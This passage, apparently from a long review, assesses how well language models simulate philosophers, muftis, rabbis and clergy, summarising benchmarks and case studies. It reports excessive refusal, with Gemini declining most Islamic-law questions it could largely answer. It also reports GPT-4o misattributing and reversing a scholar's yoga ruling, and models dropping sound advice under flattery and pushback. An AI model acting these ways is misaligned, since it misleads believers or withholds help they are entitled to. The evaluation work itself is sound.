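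The simulations also reproduced differences between physicists and philosophers, but made them smaller. Real physicists were more inclined than real philosophers to think that science reveals what the world is really like, by 4.3 points, compared with 2.3 in the simulations. Real philosophers gave more coherent answers than real physicists, by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 in the simulations. A second questionnaire on scientific realism gave similar results for physicists. Newer models did no better. The average gap was 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano, against 8.4 for GPT-3.5.

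Both sets of results can be right, because Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's favourable results are about averages. They too found that the personas' views varied less than people's, and they concede that a persona can bear only a limited resemblance to the individual it simulates.

The answer format also affects how accurate the personas appear. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of physicists and 40% of philosophers accept some claim. On a scale from 0 to 100, it can have every physicist answer 60 and every philosopher 40, which preserves the 20-point difference between the group averages. If each persona must accept or reject the claim, the model's best guess for each physicist is "accept" and for each philosopher "reject", which increases the difference to 100 points. A model with the same knowledge would therefore look accurate in the first study and prone to stereotypes in the second.

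This doesn't explain why the differences between groups were smaller in the simulations than among real people. If GPT-3.5 had answered with each group's true average, it would have reproduced the full 4.3-point difference. It may not have learned those averages, or a description such as "experimental physicist" may have moved it only part of the way from its default answer.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest that a judge probably couldn't tell the simulated population from the real one, because the ranges of their scores overlap. That seems doubtful if the judge could see all the answers, since hundreds of simulated ratings clustered in the middle would be easy to recognise. The middle of the scale is also the least useful place for a panel of advisers to cluster.

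### The answers models give as themselves

A model given a thin profile may also answer as it would without a persona. Shi and Haupt did not test their models without personas, so they cannot say how often this happened. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 survey directly to several leading models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that most of them often agreed with one another even where philosophers tend to disagree. This surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having quite different outlooks.

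Freeborn's models also differed from philosophers on some questions. They favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, whereas 48% of philosophers in the survey thought eating meat permissible, 26.5% favoured vegetarianism and 18.4% veganism. They treated reasons as more fundamental than value in ethics, while philosophers more often chose value. Freeborn cautions against calling these answers beliefs, since they may be inconsistent and may change under pressure in conversation.

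Questions like these can help show whether a simulated philosopher's answer reflects the profession or the model's own view. The question of God's existence is less informative because 66.9% of philosophers are atheists and models usually give atheism as their own view too, so a simulated philosopher's atheism could come from either. The two views differ on eating animals. The best guess is that a typical philosopher accepts eating meat, so if most simulated philosophers were vegetarians, that would suggest the models were giving their own views.

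Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, separates them more sharply. A very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Some philosophers take only the closed box, because people who do so usually end up rich. Others take both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

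*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of all philosophers surveyed would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% would take only one. Among decision theorists, 73% would take both and 21% would take one. Models with no persona strongly favor taking one, and in one informal trial Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 took only the closed box in all five of their runs. A faithful simulation of decision theorists would therefore have to depart from the model's default answer most of the time. Shi and Haupt don't report how often their simulated decision theorists did so.

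On some moral questions, the model's own view matches its best guess about philosophers, so a minority view can disappear whether the model gives its own answer or the one it thinks most likely. The survey asked whether one ought to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, and 56% of the philosophers said no while 22% said yes. In the same informal trial, no model endorsed pushing him in any run, although GPT-4o has done so when asked the question in another way. A user who asked ten simulated philosophers could easily get ten noes, although about two in ten real philosophers said yes.

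Asking each model Shi and Haupt's 100 questions without a profile would show how far each profile shifted the model's answers, and whether it shifted them toward those of the philosopher it described. This would take only 100 more prompts per model.

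## Muftis and rabbis: ruling within a legal tradition

Muftis and rabbis answer moral questions as jurists, from texts and precedents that their communities treat as binding, whereas philosophers can revise their premises. Part of the jurists' reasoning is easy to check, because reference works record what each school of Islamic law holds. Most tests of language models cover this part, but few cover applying the law to a new question or a particular person, where a jurist has to use judgment.

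### How a jurist reaches a ruling

The main sources of Islamic law are the Quran and the hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Sunni Muslims recognise four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, as equally valid. Each school, or madhhab, has its own methods of deriving rules from these sources, and a mufti usually trains in one school.

The schools can disagree about what a single precedent means. Muhammad once held a funeral prayer for the Najashi, an Abyssinian king who had died far away. The Hanafi and Maliki schools regard this as a special privilege of the Prophet, so they do not prescribe funeral prayers for people whose bodies are elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe such prayers, arguing that a claim of special privilege needs evidence.

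A fatwa applies such rules to a person's situation. According to *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026), the mufti considers precedents, the aims of the law and the questioner's circumstances, and is morally and religiously responsible for the answer.

Rabbis work from the Talmud, later codes of Jewish law, and responsa (the written answers of earlier rabbis). In *AI and Jewish Law*, Broyde distinguishes several things a rabbi does when deciding a question. The rabbi extends known rules to new cases and weighs authorities that different communities rank differently. He may forbid something the law permits if the times require it, and he sometimes finds a new principle in an old text. No court of appeal settles disagreements between rabbis, and rabbis can still rely on minority opinions in a time of need.

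Broyde cites Rabbi David Cohen's view that a decisor, a rabbi who issues rulings, must take religious responsibility for them and give the answer that is correct for the person asking. The same rabbi may therefore rightly give two people different answers to the same question. A simulation given only the question could match at most one of those answers.

### Stating a school's rule

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know the settled rules. Its benchmark, FiqhQA, has 120 questions about prayer, fasting, ritual purity, marriage and divorce, charity and pilgrimage. For each question, the researchers took four reference answers, one for each school, from a standard Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. In English and Arabic, this makes 960 items. Six models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked each answer as fully correct, partly correct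 or wrong.

| Fully correct answers | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56% | 37% | 41% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| Fanar, English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31% | 23% | 28% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31% | 17% | 28% | 26% |

GPT-4o was one of the models tested, and it also graded the answers. It had drafted the questions and reference answers too, using rulings that the researchers extracted by hand. Native Arabic speakers checked the drafts, and human annotators graded a tenth of the models' answers. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators at 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.82 and 0.69.

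Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because the web has more Hanafi material. Mistakes in the reference answers could also have contributed. The researchers know the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so the answers for the other schools may contain more mistakes. But if that were the main cause, every model should do better on Hanafi questions, and Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, did not do better on them in English.

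The low scores in Arabic are surprising, since the source was in Arabic and the English versions were translations. Strict marking partly explains them. Another 53% of GPT-4o's Arabic answers were partly correct, and an answer could miss full marks for adding relevant information, as muftis often do. Legal terms also cause difficulty because their meanings vary between schools. *Wajib* has a narrower meaning in the Hanafi school than in the others, where it means the same as *fard* (obligatory), so two answers can use the same word and still state different rules.

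Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, used multiple-choice questions in Arabic instead. In 820 of their 4,000 questions on Islamic law, the model must pick the ruling of a named school. They took the rulings from an encyclopedia of the four schools commissioned by Al-Azhar University in Cairo. A professor of comparative jurisprudence there reviewed a sample of 213 questions on Islamic law and approved 207.

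One question asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The correct answer is that this is a communal obligation, meaning that if enough people do it, nobody else has to. The wrong options include the Maliki position, that it is recommended, and the Hanbali one, that it is an individual obligation.

A man who works late might ask whether he does wrong by praying at home while others pray at his local mosque. Under the Hanbali rule he does, unless he has an excuse. Under the Shafi'i rule he does not, because the others have already met the obligation. Under the Maliki rule he does not either, because there is no obligation, although he misses the merit of attending. If the mosque closes and nobody prays together any more, the whole community is at fault under the Shafi'i rule, but nobody is under the Maliki rule. A simulated Shafi'i mufti who applied the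 Maliki rule would therefore answer the man correctly only while the mosque was open.

The next table gives accuracy on all questions about a single school, including some that ask for more than the school's ruling. Guessing would score 25%.

| Correct choices | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 85.9% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
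| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.8% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 44.9% |

No school is consistently the hardest. GPT-4o scores far higher on this multiple-choice benchmark than on FiqhQA in Arabic, although the two use different questions. Recognising the right rule among four options is easier than producing it, and a user who consults a simulated mufti does not supply the options. One recurring mistake was to give the ruling of a different school from the one requested.

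### The school a model chooses by default

Many users will not name a school. To find out which school models follow in that case, Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 questions that mention no school and offer four correct answers, one from each. In one example, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi school holds that the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object, while the other three hold that it is invalid. A model that chose at random would tell her three times in four that she could not marry this way, which is wrong for her if she follows the Hanafi school.

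The defaults varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools' answers almost equally often, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models specialised in Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32 to 33% of the time. More accurate models had a moderate tendency to choose more evenly among the schools.

The sizes of these preferences are uncertain because the reported figures conflict. After correcting for testing 26 models, Abdelaal and colleagues found a statistically significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5, whose chi-squared statistic, a measure of departure from an even split, was 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer on 35.6% of 800 questions, its statistic must be at least 48. Either that percentage or the claim about significance is wrong, or GPT-5.1's figure comes from far fewer questions.

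Splitting answers evenly among the schools of Islamic law is a reasonable goal for a reference tool, but it would be odd in a simulated mufti. A jurist trained in the Maliki school gives Maliki answers nearly all the time, while a model with an even split switches schools from question to question. Ahmad (2025), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, warns against blending legal traditions without telling the user, and recommends labelling each opinion with its school. A chatbot could also ask which school the user follows. Either would help more than balancing the default answers across schools, because a user who asks one question sees only one answer.

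### Knowing when not to answer

Muslim jurists have a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. Atif and colleagues tested whether models would admit ignorance on a tenth of FiqhQA, 48 questions in each language, using two prompts that told the model to do so if it had the slightest doubt. The stricter prompt added that the user would be fined and imprisoned for any mistake.

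In Arabic, Gemini declined to answer about 90% of the questions under either prompt. Nearly all of its few answers under the milder prompt were correct, but it was far too cautious, since it had been at least partly correct on 77% of the Arabic questions when it had to answer. In English, GPT-4o answered every question under the milder prompt and got about 45% wrong. Fanar declined to answer 25% of the English questions under the milder prompt but only 4% under the stricter one, and more than half of its answers under the stricter prompt were wrong.

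A competent mufti declines the questions he can't answer and rules on the rest. These models' willingness to answer depended heavily on the language and the wording of the warning, which have little to do with whether a jurist would know the rule. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at declining only the questions they would get wrong, but high scores on multiple-choice questions can't show that they are.

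### Fourteen fatwas on yoga

Jan's test came closer to asking a model to imitate particular jurists. In June 2025 he asked GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, what each of 14 Islamic institutions and scholars had ruled about yoga, and compared its replies with their published fatwas. Some authorities forbid yoga because of its origins in Hindu worship, while others permit the physical exercises if people leave out the chants, meditation and religious symbols.

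Jan judged six replies correct and eight wrong, and every error made the ruling more permissive. GPT-4o linked to a video in which Sheikh Assim al-Hakeem forbids yoga, but reported that he allowed it and attributed a similarly named scholar's words to him. It cited a fatwa about a fertility treatment as evidence that a Zambian institution permitted yoga for medical conditions. It claimed to find no specific ruling from three other authorities and guessed that they would be permissive, but all three had published prohibitions, one with more than 345,000 views.

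Three of the eight errors are debatable. According to Jan's own summaries, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta accepts yoga's physical movements but forbids the name "yoga", Malaysia's National Fatwa Council objects to yoga that includes religious or spiritual elements, and the website IslamWeb says that yoga without them may be permissible but is not recommended. GPT-4o replied that all three allow purely physical yoga. Jan counted these replies as wrong because he considered the fatwas more prohibitive.

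If we count them as correct, GPT-4o was right about nine of the 14 authorities, and its five remaining errors all concern outright prohibitions. On the same count, seven authorities forbid yoga altogether and seven accept some purely physical form of it, so a program that always answered "allowed if purely physical" would get seven right. GPT-4o did better than this program only on South Africa's Muslim Judicial Council and the preacher Zakir Naik, whose prohibitions are well known online. Under Jan's stricter scoring, GPT-4o would still get two more right than the program, six compared with four.

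GPT-4o therefore seems to give much the same moderate opinion under all 14 names, except on two well-known prohibitions. We would expect this if it gave a generic answer whenever it couldn't clearly recall the ruling. But that can't explain its answer about the video of al-Hakeem, where it found the right source and still reversed the ruling. The sample is also small and covers only one topic, on which the popular answer is lenient. Testing a topic on which most online material is strict would show whether the model favors permissive rulings or common ones.

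The task was also easier than simulating a mufti, because the rulings were already public and the questions were about what an authority had said, with no details of anyone's circumstances. A separate benchmark, JaleesBench, tests models on giving counsel rather than rulings.

### A new question about the priestly blessing

Broyde's test did require new legal reasoning. Broyde, a law professor at Emory University and a former director of a rabbinical court, had written a Hebrew article on whether a *kohen*, a man of priestly descent, may perform the priestly blessing in synagogue if he is in a same-sex relationship. Almost nobody had written on this question before. He concluded that Jewish law permits it, and that a community could forbid it only as an exceptional measure.

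In 2023 he had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, translate the texts used in his article one at a time. He then asked it for about 500 words on whether a priest in a same-sex marriage may give the blessing, a question none of the texts discusses directly.

ChatGPT reasoned that even serious sins generally do not disqualify a priest from giving the blessing, but that breaking rules specific to priests, such as by marrying a woman forbidden to them, can. Because the ban on sex between men applies to all Jewish men, not just priests, it concluded that a priest in a same-sex marriage might "technically still be allowed" to give the blessing. Broyde considers this the core reasoning the question requires, and it supports his own conclusion.

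Later answers were less settled. The second, which Broyde thought the best, again leaned towards permission but left the decision to a competent authority. When he asked for a more complex answer, the third reached no verdict. An essay of about 2,500 words suggested that many authorities would probably consider the priest ineligible. Broyde judged this longer answer weaker, but a user who asked only for the essay would have received a conclusion opposed to his.

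Broyde compared the answers with his own analysis and likened the process to grading law school exams. He used no independent graders or marking scheme, and he knew which answers came from the model. His criticisms are still specific enough to be useful. He notes that even the best answer missed that three of its sources all seem to permit the blessing unless the priest's relationship is one forbidden only to priests. Those sources supported a firmer ruling, but the answer treated them as if they conflicted.

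Broyde's colleague Paul Wolpe put nearly the same question to ChatGPT without the texts. The answer cited no sources and contrasted traditional with progressive views. Broyde called it "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law". The texts clearly made a difference, but another friend of Broyde's, Steven Weiner, pointed out that choosing a few relevant sources from an enormous literature is hard, and that Broyde had done it for the model. Broyde had also chosen them while building his own argument, so his selection may already have reflected some of his conclusion.

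Researchers could separate these effects by giving a model the whole library and recording which sources it picked. They could also give it the sources chosen by a rabbi who reached the opposite conclusion. If the model agreed with whoever chose the sources, its agreement with Broyde would be weak evidence of its legal judgment.

A smaller trial suggests that such judgment matters where rabbis disagree. In an undated answer on Yeshiva.co, a rabbi describes asking three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one accepted answer, but on the disputed foods their answers differed and some models were more accurate than others. Models also did worse on questions that divide economists. A user can't resolve a dispute in Jewish law by taking the majority view of several models, because the right answer may depend on her community's custom.

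### Knowing the person who asks

Some of what a jurist needs to know about a questioner is easy to put in a prompt. Broyde gives the example of a Passover custom that differs between Hasidic Jews and Jews from Middle Eastern communities. ChatGPT appropriately changed its answer depending on which community the questioner named. Need, fear and family circumstances are harder to convey, and the questioner may not know which details matter.

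In *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, Rabbi Michael Avraham, an Israeli writer on philosophy and Jewish law, argues that even a human rabbi may be unable to rule on a situation he knows only from a description. He discusses a rabbi in the Kovno Ghetto during the Holocaust who held that the ordinary laws of property did not apply there. Avraham thinks a later scholar who has never lived in such conditions cannot judge that ruling. He makes the same point about an elderly, conservative rabbi whose former student asks him about women's roles in a modern synagogue. The teacher may know more law, but the student has to decide because he knows the community.

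Avraham does not think this rules out a machine, although in his view a machine has no experiences at all. He argues that a rabbi needs to consider the questioner's feelings but doesn't need to share them, and that a model might learn to take them into account by imitation. He proposes training a model on recordings of people asking questions, including their tone of voice and body language, together with the rabbis' rulings. Researchers would then compare the model's rulings with those of human rabbis.

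Avraham thinks a large remaining gap would suggest that human empathy picks up something beyond words and other sensory signals, but the gap could also arise because the model had too few examples or learned badly from them. The researchers would also need a second rabbi's rulings as a baseline. The experiment would still be a better test of fidelity than any of those above, because it includes the person as well as the legal question.

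### A chatbot built on Rabbi Avraham's writings

Avraham now has a chatbot. Shmuel Gabay proposed it and built it with Oren Margalit. According to its introductory page, *Michi-bot*, it draws on all of Avraham's books and the articles on his website, and its makers recommend running it on OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking. Users can ask for exact quotations with links, or for a comparison of what he has written in different places. These features give users some protection against mistaking an old view for a current one, which could happen with the Dennett model.

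The makers warn that the answers are a computer reconstruction, not the rabbi's official position. They also tell people not to use the bot for rulings, partly because its material is mainly philosophical. The bot therefore simulates Avraham more as a thinker than as a decisor. The page reports no test of how well the bot matches him.

A test would be fairly easy to run, since Avraham regularly answers readers on his website. The bot's makers could keep his most recent replies out of its material and compare its answers with his, as in the test proposed for Appiah.

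Avraham has reason to want such a comparison. In his 2023 column *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, he asked ordinary ChatGPT whether AI should issue rulings in Jewish law. ChatGPT listed ways AI could assist rabbis and concluded that AI should not replace them. Avraham called the answer "fairly generic" and predictable, and noticed that its conclusion closely resembled that of Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, with whom he disagrees. The prompt did not ask for Avraham's view, so the answer was not a failed simulation of him, but it does show which answer his bot has to depart from to represent him.

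In the same column he recalls that a random text generator, much more primitive than ChatGPT, could produce convincing passages in the style of the mystical thinker Rav Kook. He thought it could never have produced an analysis like those of Akiva Eiger, a Talmudist known for rigorous legal argument. He argues that sermons and reflections can succeed through mood and association, whereas a legal analogy has to be sound. If he is right, a chatbot could convincingly imitate a rabbi's conversation long before it could reproduce his rulings.

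### Whether a ruling needs a qualified person

Many religious scholars would object to a machine's rulings even if every one of them matched a jurist's. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Issuing a ruling is a religious act as well as a statement about the law.
2. Only a qualified person who is bound by that law and answerable for the ruling can perform the act.
3. A language model is not such a person.
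4. Its answer is therefore not a ruling, even if a jurist would have given exactly the same one.

Jan accepts the conclusion for Islamic law. He writes that a qualified scholar's fatwa is valid even if another scholar disagrees, but a generated one has no legitimacy even if it matches a scholar's. Ahmad adds that Islamic scholars traditionally derive authority from chains of transmission, legal method and scholarly consensus, and that a mufti answers to God and the community. When a chatbot answers, developers, institutions and the people who chose the data share responsibility. Atif and colleagues mention a related tradition that a jurist who makes a sincere effort earns a reward even when he errs. On this view, the effort has value apart from the answer, and a model makes no such effort.

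Some rabbis make a similar argument. Rabbi Gil Student, whom Broyde quotes, holds that only those who belong to the covenant and fulfil its commandments can create a new legal reality by ruling. Rabbi Yaakov Ariel told an interviewer that only human thought can decide Jewish law. He cited another rabbi's opinion that it is better to have a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that did not.

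Avraham replies that Ariel could mean two things. If Ariel worries that a machine will get the law wrong, people can test it, for instance with rabbinic ordination exams. If the worry is that a machine lacks authority even when it is right, Avraham answers that today's rabbis lack that kind of authority too. The Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, could bind people by its decisions. People follow modern rabbis because they are experts and likely to be right, and a machine could in principle become an expert too. He considers it absurd to prefer the mistaken scroll-checker.

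Avraham responds in a similar way to Cherlow's arguments that a rabbi must fit the ruling to the person and that people often ask a question in order to form a relationship with him. Avraham thinks a rabbi should set out the legal options and the drawbacks of each, and leave the choice to the questioner. He also says that someone who wants a relationship can go to a human rabbi, but that this is no reason to forbid others from asking a machine. In his later column he qualifies the first reply, accepting that a rabbi needs to understand someone's situation even to present the options properly.

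The disagreement is about whether accuracy is enough to qualify an AI to rule on Jewish law. According to the answer on Yeshiva.co, people may one day trust AI for clearly established law, much as they would ask a knowledgeable friend. For new or conflicted cases, the answer cites the process in Deuteronomy, in which human scholars decide, and a passage in the Talmud in which their decision outweighs even a divine omen. If a sign from heaven can't overrule the scholars, a very accurate program presumably can't either. Avraham's distinction suggests the response that these texts concern bodies with formal authority, which no modern rabbi has. Measuring a model's accuracy can't settle this dispute, because it is about Jewish law.

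One of Avraham's readers raised the harder objection that human judgment partly determines what counts as sound legal reasoning, so a machine can't be right independently of that judgment. Avraham answered that software might do well in inexact subjects too, and that he relies on arguments, whoever makes them. A scholar can do that, but a layperson who can't assess the arguments has to trust somebody. Before trusting a machine, she can reasonably ask for a long record of its rulings that qualified people have checked.

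A program can have either authority or fidelity without the other. Suppose a program correctly predicted 99 of a rabbi's next 100 rulings. Someone who accepts the argument from authority could use it to learn what the rabbi would probably say, but would still have to ask the rabbi for a ruling. In Dubai, by contrast, the government's Islamic affairs department runs a chatbot, Virtual Ifta, that answers a fixed set of common questions. The department backs those answers, but the program need not reason as a mufti would about a question outside the set.

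Simulating a rabbi faithfully can conflict with being honest about the model's lack of authority. ChatGPT told Broyde to consult a competent authority in all but the first of its answers. That was honest, because the model had no standing to rule, but a rabbi qualified to rule will often simply give a ruling when asked. A simulation that did the same would be more faithful, but it would also seem to claim an authority it lacks. It could avoid this by speaking about the rabbi in the third person, as Peter Singer's chatbot sometimes does about Singer. It would say how the rabbi would probably rule and on which sources, and the user could take that answer to him.

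## Pastors, priests and spiritual advisers

Pastors, priests and chaplains sometimes give rulings, but much of their work is counselling people on what to do about a bereavement, a failing marriage or a bad conscience. A good adviser knows what the tradition holds, what it leaves open, and when someone needs a doctor, a lawyer or the police more than religious advice. Four benchmarks from 2026 test language models on parts of this work, but none compares the models' answers with what clergy would say in the same cases.

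### What is settled, what is open and when to refer

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) begins with three questions. The first is whether the Trinity, the doctrine that God is three persons in one being, is a core Christian belief or just one interpretation. Historic Christianity has a settled answer to this. The second comes from someone whose Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his baptism as a baby was real, which calls for a fair account of both views. The third comes from someone who feels unsafe at home but whose spouse says the church's teaching on submission means staying. That person needs help to reach safety before any discussion of scripture.

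Chao's benchmark, FMG-BENCH, has 120 scenarios: 25 on core doctrines, 35 on serious disagreements between churches, 25 on less certain matters such as the end times, and 35 on pastoral problems such as grief, addiction and abuse. Fourteen models answered them without special instructions and with three sets of instructions. The basic set told a model to explain its reasoning, cite only what it could support, leave decisions to the user, and recommend human help in cases of danger or severe distress. Three other models scored the answers from 0 to 100. They capped the score for some errors. For example, a reply that missed a risk of self-harm could score at most 49, however well written.

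| Average score | No instructions | Basic instructions | Instructions to compare Christian views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core doctrine | 84.5 | 88.0 | 84.8 |
| Disagreements between churches | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| Less certain matters | 90.1 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| Pastoral problems | 85.7 | 92.3 | 88.6 |

The basic instructions raised every model's average score, with a mean gain of 3.96 points. Of all the parts of the scoring, recommending human help when the user needed it improved the most, from 85.9 to 96.7. The instructions had told the models to do this, so the gain shows that they can follow the rule and that some of them neglect it when not told. Asking for a comparison of Christian views helped less with pastoral problems, probably because comparing denominations does little to help someone in danger.

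Chao acknowledges that the division into core and secondary doctrines is Protestant. Catholic and Orthodox Christians do not regard the sacraments or the ordination of priests as secondary. FMG-BENCH adjusts its marking for these traditions, so an answer to a Catholic question loses marks if it presents a defined dogma as private opinion.

No clergy have checked the scores yet. Chao instead had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers: a Southern Baptist pastor, a Catholic theologian, an Orthodox priest, a Presbyterian pastor and a Pentecostal hospital chaplain. These simulated reviewers marked answers to 30 of the scenarios and gave lower marks than the model judges 92% of the time. The gap averaged 6.5 points for answers written without instructions and 9.0 for answers written with the basic instructions. If those 30 scenarios are typical, the gain from the basic instructions would be about 1.5 points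 by the reviewers' marks, rather than 3.96.

The five simulated reviewers agreed closely about theological and pastoral quality (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.88). Chao takes this as strong agreement across traditions, but the reviewers may have agreed because the same model simulated all of them. In the text-labelling study described earlier, different expert personas on the same model agreed about as closely. A real Southern Baptist pastor and Orthodox priest might well disagree more about the same answers.

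### How often models mention religion

In ordinary use, people rarely tell a model to answer as a pastor. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models bring up religion unprompted. Its AllFaith benchmark has 150 everyday questions that don't mention religion, such as how to practise forgiveness or whether friends may lie to each other. A model judge counted any reference to a religion, religious practice or religious leader. The 27 models tested made such a reference in about 8% of their answers on average.

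Wingate and colleagues asked 1,125 American adults whether they expected answers to various questions to refer to religion. Each person rated ten questions from a pool of 343, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was about 3, or "maybe". According to a news report reposted by Currier (2026), people expected religion in 45 to 59% of answers, depending on the topic, while models mentioned it in 5 to 16%.

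These figures exaggerate the gap for everyday questions in general, because Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone might expect a neighbour to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so.

The judge may also have been stricter than the scoring rule. In one published example, GPT-5.4 replied to someone who had made many mistakes in the past year. It recommended apologies, practical repairs and, if the mistakes were serious, talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The judge recorded no reference to religion, although a spiritual adviser is arguably a religious leader.

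Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more often in response to abstract questions than to practical situations such as grief. Their results are inconsistent on this point, since they also list grief among the themes on which models scored higher. In the figures Currier reposted, grief had the highest rate of religious references, at 16%.

AllFaith describes the generic voice that a clerical persona has to replace, though it doesn't test simulated clergy. A pastor listening to someone describe a year of mistakes will probably talk about repentance and forgiveness. A model with a weak pastor persona may give the same practical advice it would give without the persona and add a blessing.

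Chatbots answering in their generic voice tend to disagree with Catholic teaching about marriage. Bierzyński (2026), in *Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the AI era*, had 15 chatbots rate 20 statements based on a decree of the Polish bishops, from 1 for complete disagreement to 5 for complete agreement. The average was 2.17. The statement that Catholic divorce is impossible in all circumstances averaged 1.4, while the statement that excluding monogamy or fidelity makes a marriage invalid averaged 3.3. Because the prompt addressed each chatbot as "an intelligent being with your own beliefs" and asked for its personal view, the low ratings don't show that the chatbots would misstate the teaching if asked to answer as a priest.

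### Keeping to a believer's faith under pressure

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's advice upholds the faith of the person asking. Its 555 scenarios came from seven religious traditions and a secular comparison group. In each, a user describes a personal decision, the model advises, and the user pushes back. Two model judges scored the advice from −1, if it went against the user's tradition, to +1, if a wise companion from that tradition would endorse it. The judges had a written standard for each scenario, based on the tradition's respected texts, such as the Catechism for Catholics.

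When five models were not told the user's tradition, their advice after the pushback scored an average of +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and the secular group, +0.10 for Judaism, Protestantism and Eastern Christianity, and −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. One line saying the user was a practising member of the faith raised the Catholic and Sunni average to +0.40. A one-page guide to good counsel in that tradition raised it to +0.71. Kadous and colleagues infer that the models can mostly advise these believers well but don't detect when such advice is called for.

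They also read a sample of the failures and found a recurring outlook that resembles secular therapy. The models presented religious duties as options, treated guilt as something to relieve, and let people renegotiate vows that had become inconvenient. This reading is informal, but it fits the pattern in the scores, because Buddhist and Taoist counsel seldom conflicts with that outlook.

One Catholic scenario shows how pressure changes the advice. The user must speak for a father who is dying of pancreatic cancer in a place where assisted dying is legal. Both siblings favour it, and the family will meet on Friday. When one line stated that the user was a practising Catholic, GPT-5.6 Terra explained that the Church cannot approve of intending a death, but that rejecting assisted dying does not mean making the father endure agony. It centred the discussion on his own wishes and suggested calling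 a priest to anoint him. The judge gave this reply +1.

The user then asked Terra to set the faith aside and say what the sensible decision would be. Terra went through a secular checklist about mental capacity and coercion, and concluded that the father's own choice would carry very great weight if those conditions were met. The score fell to −1. Answering the user's new question is defensible for a general assistant but a serious failure for a simulated priest, because a priest who sets his faith aside on request is no longer giving a priest's advice.

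When models first gave a correct answer to a user who had stated a faith, they later retreated from it at least partly in about one in six conversations. With the guide, three of the five models retreated very little under pressure. All six kinds of pushback, which included flattery, insistence and misquoted authority, were bad reasons to change sound advice, so a model that never changed a correct first answer would get full marks. FaithfulBench doesn't test whether models change their advice when a user gives them an important fact or a good argument, as a real adviser would.

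### Catholic doctrine in general terms

Advice can also fail a believer by being too general. Kadous and colleagues cite a Catholic case study by Jonathan Karr, Matthew Lad and others, which found that models reduce distinct theological claims to general perspectives. The abstract, in Central Catholic Library's *Equivocation and Erosion*, attributes this to training on vast datasets, which leads models to blend diverse views. This can make information more widely accessible, but it can also dilute beliefs foundational to Catholicism.

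Suppose a Catholic asks what happens to the bread at Mass, and a model replies that Christians experience Christ's presence in the meal in different ways. This is true of Christians as a whole, but it omits the Catholic belief, which priests are ordained to teach, that the bread becomes the body of Christ. Automated scoring can easily miss the omission because nothing in the reply is false. Chao's simulated reviewers flagged 177 cases of flattened disagreement that the model judges had missed.

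### A one-page guide and an Islamic assistant

Developers can build a specialized assistant for a religious tradition, or users can give a general model better instructions. Kadous and Olsen (2026) compared the two approaches for Sunni Islam in *JaleesBench*. They wrote 140 scenarios based on a classical collection of verses and sayings about character, and tested eight systems on them, using the same kinds of pushback and the same scale from −1 to +1. One system was Ansari, an Islamic assistant that adds retrieval and its own instructions to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

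| Score after pushback | Faith not stated | Faith stated | With one-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.28 | +0.73 | +0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.48 | −0.13 | +0.12 |

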